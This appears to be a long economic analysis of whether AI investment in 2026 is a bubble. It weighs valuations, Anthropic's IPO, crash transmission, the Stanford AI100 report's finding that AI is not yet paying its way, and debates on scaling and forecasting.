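Official warnings are the most widely quoted evidence for a bubble. In October 2025 the Bank of England said the risk of a sharp fall in markets had increased, and Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, compared share valuations with those of the internet boom. The Bank for International Settlements judged the risks moderate in January 2026 but warned about the AI boom in June. Huxiu counts 58 public warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international bodies and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, up from fewer than ten in the previous decade.

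The 58 warnings are not independent evidence, since the institutions read each other's reports and look at the same prices. Warnings can also be right but come far too early to help an investor. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, asked in a December 1996 speech whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed up share prices. The S&P 500 then doubled, and at its lowest point after the crash, in October 2002, it was still slightly higher than on the day of the speech. Central banks issue such warnings mainly so that banks and funds will prepare for a fall, which is worth doing even if the chance of one is modest.

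Several people who sell AI have been nearly as frank. Fortune reports that Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought AI was probably in a bubble and that Sam Altman of OpenAI expected some investors "to lose a lot of money", but Huang disagreed.

Private investors are certainly in more of a hurry than in 2021, the peak of the last technology boom. Huxiu combines several signs of this into an index, by which 2026 is easily the hottest of the past eleven years:

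| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of US venture capital | 35.3 percent | 82.7 percent |
| Typical time between an AI company's funding rounds | 15 months | 7 months |
| Yearly increase in AI companies' valuations | 1.88 times | 3.52 times |
| Share of funding rounds worth $1 billion or more | 4.4 percent | 17.8 percent |

This is good evidence that investors are excited, but they have reason to be. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it was a year earlier. If a company's sales grow twelvefold while its valuation grows 3.5 times, its shares become cheaper relative to its sales.

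People who doubt that there is a bubble point out that AI companies can't get enough computing power. Much of the fibre laid during the telecoms boom was unused in 2001, whereas in 2026 companies were paying extra to rent chips at short notice. This difference counts against the claim that companies have already built too much.

But investors, including Nvidia, fund part of the demand, because developers such as OpenAI spend more than they earn. CTech puts OpenAI's commitments for hardware and cloud services at $1.15 trillion. If investors stopped covering the developers' losses, some of the shortage would disappear, but not all of it, because Anthropic's customers were already paying enough to cover its computing bills by the middle of 2026.

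Investments in customers can also make profits look better than they are. Suppose a chipmaker owns a tenth of an AI developer whose valuation rises from $500 billion to $750 billion in a new funding round. The chipmaker's stake is now worth $25 billion more, and depending on the accounting rules, it may record that increase as profit although it has received no cash. Its own shares then look cheaper relative to its profit, which may persuade people to buy them. If the developer's valuation later falls back to $500 billion, the chipmaker records a $25 billion loss, probably when it is also losing orders.

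Relative to their sales, the big companies are valued lower than big companies were in 2000. At its peak, Cisco was worth about 29 times its annual revenue. A 103 percent increase on Nvidia's revenue of about $57 billion in the autumn quarter of 2025 gives roughly $116 billion a quarter, or $463 billion a year. Nvidia was worth less than 13 times that annual figure at its October 2026 peak, and about 7 times by 20 November.

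The comparison is reassuring only if the sales last, because a price-to-sales ratio of 7 becomes 14 if revenue halves and the share price stays the same. Nvidia's revenue comes from other companies' capital expenditure, which they can cut quickly. Cisco's annual revenue fell by about 15 percent after the dot-com crash, because the telecoms companies that had been its best customers ran out of money.

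Nvidia's best customers are financially much stronger than WorldCom was. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta make large profits from shopping, software and advertising, and could write off a bad investment in data centres without going bankrupt. This protects their lenders more than their shareholders, but the protection is shrinking each year because the companies now spend about as much cash as their businesses bring in and have begun to borrow heavily. Oracle, CoreWeave and the separate companies that own many data centres have less to fall back on.

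The historical evidence is unclear too. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You found 40 occasions since 1926 when an American industry's shares at least doubled within two years. In 21 of those cases, the shares fell by 40 percent or more at some point in the next two years, but anyone who sold after every such rise would also have missed almost as many long booms.

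On this evidence, overbuilding is a more serious risk for the data centres due to open in 2028 than for those already running. Whether share prices are too high depends on how fast AI revenue grows over the next ten years, which is hard to judge even when a company has just published its accounts.

### Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, nine days after the AI100 report came out. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81.3 billion by Huxiu's figure. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes the flotation as the largest on record. The shares closed their first day up 17 percent, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Terrats's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) reports that they had fallen below the offer price within a week. Forlini reports that by 4 December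 they were about 45 percent above it.

A few assumptions turn these prices into a forecast. Suppose that shareholders want a return of 10 percent a year, that Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no more shares, and that in 2036 investors will value it at 25 times its annual profit. If a quarter of its revenue is profit by then, the revenue it needs is:

$$\text{revenue needed in 2036} = \frac{\text{value today} \times 1.10^{10}}{25 \times 0.25}$$

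Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Starting from there, each share price requires a particular rate of growth:

| | Share price | Value of the company | Revenue needed in 2036 | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion | $620 billion | 25 percent |
| End of first day | $97 | $1.75 trillion | $730 billion | 27 percent |
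| 4 December | about $120 | $2.2 trillion | $900 billion | 29 percent |

Buyers are therefore betting that Anthropic's revenue will grow to about the size of Walmart's, and that Anthropic will keep a much larger share of it as profit. Very few companies have grown by more than 25 percent a year for ten years starting from such high revenue. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in its latest quarter, and at that pace it would reach that level in about a year and a half.

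The table also helps to explain why the price moved so much. A price of $83 implies growth of 25 percent a year, while $120 implies 29 percent, and nobody can forecast a company's growth over ten years that precisely. Large swings are to be expected when nearly all of a company's value lies in profits it hasn't made yet, so they don't show that buyers are being foolish. But if revenue grew by 15 percent a year, a share would be worth only about $37 today, even though revenue would quadruple by 2036.

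The shares rose 17 percent on their first day, which looked fairly ordinary. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who keeps records of American flotations, finds that the average first-day rise since 1980 is a little under 20 percent. In 1999 and 2000 it was about 65 percent. The smaller rise is some evidence that investors weren't in the sort of frenzy that preceded the dot-com crash, although the flotation was so large that buyers still made about $14 billion in a day.

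Investors who buy at $120 may expect Anthropic to earn enough to justify the price, or they may expect to sell to someone else at $150. The share price is the same in either case, so it doesn't rule out a bubble. The flotation also put only about 5 percent of the company on the market, and existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for the first few months, so a fairly small number of eager buyers can set the price for the whole company.

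Anthropic's success is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. The day after Anthropic raised a record sum, Nvidia was worth $2.5 trillion less than at its peak. The month before, the chatbot company Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy protection. Huxiu reports that Google paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and that Disney later offered $20 million for what was left of the company.

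A high share price shows that investors expect large returns later. Until those returns arrive, the $81 billion adds to the amount that AI has to pay back. It would cover only about nine months of Anthropic's committed spending.

### How a fall would spread

A fall in AI shares would reach households first, through pensions and savings. According to International Intrigue, a newsletter on world affairs, the seven technology giants make up a third of the American stock market, and American shares make up about 56 percent of the value of all the world's shares. If these seven companies lost half their value and every other share held steady, $100,000 invested in a fund tracking the American market would lose about $17,000. The same amount in a fund tracking the whole world's shares would lose more than $9,000, so savers outside the United States would lose money too.

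Americans cut their spending by about three cents a year for each dollar of wealth they lose, according to a common estimate, though economists' estimates vary. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the IMF, estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com one would cost American households more than $20 trillion. At three cents per dollar, they would spend $600 billion less a year, or 2 percent of GDP. The true effect might be smaller, because the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares and can lose a lot of money without changing how they live.

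Losses on loans can do more harm than losses on shares. The dot-com crash destroyed about $5 trillion of share value, but the recession that followed was mild. The 2008 housing crash caused a much worse recession because banks and other lenders had borrowed to make loans that went bad, and then stopped lending even to healthy businesses. AI investment in 2026 fell between these two cases. Most of the money still came from the companies' own profits and shareholders, but borrowing was growing quickly, and much of it came from private credit funds, whose loans are harder for outsiders to see. If a developer couldn't pay for a data centre it had leased, the owner might default on its loans, and the losses would reach the insurers and pension funds that had invested in the private credit funds.

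The fall in investment itself would probably do the most immediate damage to growth. Huxiu finds that companies developing leading AI models raised $294 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, three times as much as in all of 2025. Developers that could no longer raise that much would have to rent less computing power, and hyperscalers with fewer customers would order fewer chips. Nvidia's sales and share price would then fall further, making it even harder for developers to raise money.

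Suppose the hyperscalers cut their capital expenditure, all of it in the United States, from $800 billion to $400 billion in a year. If 60 percent of the spending had gone on imports, American output would fall by $160 billion, or about half a percent of GDP, before counting the reduced spending of electricians and engineers who lost income. Foreign suppliers would lose the other $240 billion in sales. Many of them are in Taiwan and South Korea, whose economies are much smaller than America's.

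Companies that buy AI could gain if data centres were left half-empty. The owners would cut prices to attract customers, as telecoms companies did after 2001, and a project that loses money at 2026 prices might make a profit if AI cost half as much. The gain would last only as long as the existing chips, unless someone was still willing to pay for new ones.

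## How was the finding received, and was it already out of date?

Hardly anyone reacted to the panel's finding that AI is not yet paying its way. In the four weeks after publication, no prominent economist, investor or AI company appears to have responded to it publicly. The Next Web did report it on publication day, in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). That headline is about the technology, but the title the site supplies to search engines and social networks is "Stanford AI100 report: AI 'is not yet paying its way'", so people who found the story through a search or a feed probably saw the economic finding first.

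The organizers drew attention to other topics. The subtitle of the German press release from idw is about faster scientific discovery, changing industries and calls for the public to have a say. The abstract in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) lists reasoning models, AI agents, the geopolitics of computing power and the evidence on work, but not investment or returns. Wooldridge presented the report at Stanford on 18 November.

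The *Financial Times* published "The Dangers of AI 'Handoverism'" on the same day. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) uses the term for the view that people should let a supremely powerful AI take charge of humanity's future. In Stanford HAI's one-line summary of the *Financial Times* piece, the panel argues that society should choose collectively how to deploy AI instead of treating it as inevitable. This argument is about power and would apply just as much if AI were hugely profitable.

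The public event in Bonn on 19 November came a little closer to economics. Winter (2026), in *AI-Revolution*, reports that researchers and the public discussed Europe's technological independence and the computing resources it needs. *Humanistischer Pressedienst*, a German news service, published an interview with the panel member Iyad Rahwan, *„KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden“* (2026), whose introduction urges Europe to use its "Sputnik moment". Both reflect a worry that Europe has too little AI infrastructure. But the report finds that the companies building most of that infrastructure aren't yet earning enough from it, so Europeans could reasonably ask whether they have lost much by waiting.

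Much of the wider argument about AI's returns appeared in the same few weeks but wasn't a response to the panel. Carollo and colleagues published their Federal Reserve paper in November but had done most of the analysis by June. Stanford HAI's *AI's Future Is Still a Choice* quotes Erik Brynjolfsson as saying at the institute's autumn conference that he had never seen "such a gap between the capabilities and what's actually on the ground". He wasn't commenting on the report, but his remark fits the panel's finding well, particularly coming from an economist who thinks the productivity gains have arrived.

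Torsten Slok had already made nearly the same two observations as the panel. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he saw no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation, or in profit margins and earnings forecasts outside the technology giants. The panel's finding met with silence in November, probably in large part because the argument was familiar by then and the panel had left its own version out of the takeaways that most journalists read.

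### How old were the panel's figures?

The panel warns in its last takeaway that its work "will be out of date by the time you read it". In Smith's list, the rest of that takeaway is about how fast AI is developing, so the warning is mainly about the technology. But the panel's economic evidence also seems to stop four or five months before publication. Its figures for stock-market gains and economic growth cover 2025, and its count of AI-related corporate bonds runs to mid-2026.

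Several things came out between then and early December that bear on the finding:

| When | What came out | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| October | Slok's comparison of profit margins | Supports it for companies outside technology |
| October and November | Anthropic's accounts | Weaken it for one seller, which made an operating profit in the second quarter and a small loss in the third |
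| November | The Federal Reserve staff paper | Supports it on productivity |
| Early December | Reports that OpenAI's revenue was flat | Support it for another seller |
| 8 December | US productivity figures for the third quarter | Weaken it slightly |

Anthropic's accounts are the only item here that might have changed the panel's wording. Had the panel seen them, it could have written that one large developer was close to paying its way, while data centre owners still had most of their investment to recover.

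The productivity data were about as recent as they could be, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first figures for a quarter more than a month after the quarter ends. If the panel had waited until December for the revised third-quarter figure, it would have gained one more quarter of noisy data.

Constantin also mentions that about a week before the report came out, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. No company's accounts reflect this yet. If the votes slow construction, companies that already own data centres may be able to charge more for them, and AI developers, who rent much of their computing power, would pay more.

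### Is scaling running out?

According to Constantin's summary, the panel thinks that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that the computing power for frontier models (the most capable ones) has become too expensive. The panel expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

A rule of thumb shows why data might run short. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), used the approximation

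$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, *N* is the number of adjustable values in it, and *D* is the number of tokens of text it trains on. They found that developers get the most from their computing power by increasing *N* and *D* in equal proportion. Developers with ten times the computing power therefore need about 3.2 times as much text, and those with a hundred times need ten times as much. Chip factories can expand quickly, much faster than people can add to the supply of good text.

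On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a different account of how AI had advanced. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

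Kaplan and the panel disagree about the past, because the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the last five years and Kaplan credits better methods. Some of the disagreement may be due to dates. Kaplan writes of "recent years", while the panel's five years include the period around ChatGPT's release, when developers enlarged their training runs enormously. They largely agree about the future. The panel expects a move towards better algorithms, which by Kaplan's account had already happened at Anthropic.

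Kaplan's figure also allows a rough check on the claim that computing costs too much. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40 percent of that:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 3{,}600} \approx 70 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

At $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent more than $17 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, over a hundred times as much. So the training run that produces any one model is a small part of that spending. Most of the rest must go to serving customers, experiments, and training that never leads to a product.

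Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits the rest of the account, because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, which need chips. A developer can keep its training runs fairly small and still spend heavily on computing power. The panel was right to worry about the cost, but making models smaller or cheaper to train won't necessarily reduce a developer's total spending.

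Kaplan co-founded Anthropic, and outsiders can't easily check its training figures. But an outside estimate points the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, twice the rate that Carollo and colleagues cite. Neither Kaplan's account nor this estimate disproves the panel's claim about data. If anything, a shortage of data gives developers another reason to look for methods that learn more from the same text.

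The move to longer reasoning would make developers' costs depend more on how much their models are used. Suppose a developer can improve its answers by the same amount either by spending another $200 million on training or by letting its existing model reason for longer, at an extra 5 cents an answer. Longer reasoning is cheaper below 4 billion answers, but at 10 billion it costs $500 million, compared with $200 million for the training. A developer that relies on longer reasoning therefore loses less if few people use its model, but makes less if the model is very popular, unless it can charge for the extra reasoning.

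The Next Web's headline about scaling "running out of road" could give the impression that AI itself is slowing down. METR's measurements show the opposite. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports on what it calls time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months:

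$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$$

That is about a tenfold increase each year. In the roughly five months between the panel's latest economic data and early December, the horizon would have grown by a factor of about two and a half.

The panel didn't claim that progress has stalled, a claim that would be hard to reconcile with METR's finding. A time horizon doesn't show how much of the improvement came from computing power, data or algorithms, so it doesn't settle the disagreement between the panel and Kaplan. The panel expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

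### Forecasts that were too low

In the *Humanistischer Pressedienst* interview, Rahwan says AI100's 2021 report was very positive about how quickly AI might develop but, even so, did not predict the coming of ChatGPT. According to Stanford HAI, Wooldridge was to close his Stanford talk by asking why AI insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of more recent forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) missed by the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, so anyone who ignored their forecasts because they had something to sell would have forecast badly.

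Todd expected faster AI progress than most people did, but his forecast was still far too low. He predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

Forecasters also underestimated revenue. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Anthropic was at $80 billion in October and OpenAI was at about $50 billion in November, for a total of roughly $130 billion, although the companies calculate annualized revenue differently.

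These misses aren't independent. If models improve faster than people expect, nearly everyone's forecasts of both test scores and sales will be too low. Todd's result is therefore better evidence of one big surprise than of a permanent habit of underestimating AI. Forecasters who have just been too low may also overcorrect, and OpenAI's revenue was flat for the two months around when Todd published.

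Returns also depend on spending, so analysts can underestimate both a company's revenue and its losses. Suppose they expect it to take in $90 billion and spend $100 billion, but it takes in $130 billion and spends $160 billion. It then loses $30 billion instead of the expected $10 billion, despite the higher revenue. Something like this has happened across the industry, where spending on data centres has risen very quickly along with sales. Anthropic is the main exception, because its revenue grew so much faster than its costs that its losses nearly disappeared.

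Todd's scoring is most useful as a warning against reading the panel's "not yet" as a prediction that AI will keep failing to pay its way, because cautious forecasts of that kind recently did worst.

### Why better models don't guarantee better returns

A model can become far more capable without its buyers making more money. Buyers have to find a use for the new ability, check the results and save more than they spend. METR's time horizon measures only the ability, and it is the task length at which a model fails half the time.

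Take a task that a programmer could do in 27 hours for $2,700. An AI attempt costs $100. If it fails, the programmer has to do the whole task anyway, so the average cost depends heavily on how long it takes to check the result:

| Time to check the AI's work | AI attempt | Checking | Redoing half the tasks | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | $100 | $300 | $1,350 | $1,750 |
| 12 hours | $100 | $1,200 | $1,350 | $2,650 |

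The same model saves 35 percent in the first row and 2 percent in the second. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers can be checked, which are the best case. A computer can test whether a program runs, but a company may not find out for a year whether a marketing plan was any good.

AI can become much more capable without returns rising much. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of respondents who credited AI with some of their organization's operating profit barely changed between 2025 and 2026. At the current rate of progress reported by METR, models would have become able to do tasks ten times as long in the year between the surveys.

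New AI abilities affect share prices much sooner than they affect company accounts. Fortune reported that shares in businesses such as wealth management, insurance broking, tax preparation and trucking fell sharply in early 2026 as developers released more capable chatbots. Investors were betting that AI would eventually take those companies' customers or force them to lower their prices. The investors may be right, but the fall in share prices doesn't give AI developers any income.

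Fast progress can even make it harder for a developer to recover its money. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and sells well until a rival releases a better one. If that takes a year, the model has to bring in about $83 million a month after serving costs to break even. If it takes four months, the model has to bring in $250 million a month. Customers benefit from getting better models sooner, but the developer has to pay for the next model before it has earned back the cost of the last.
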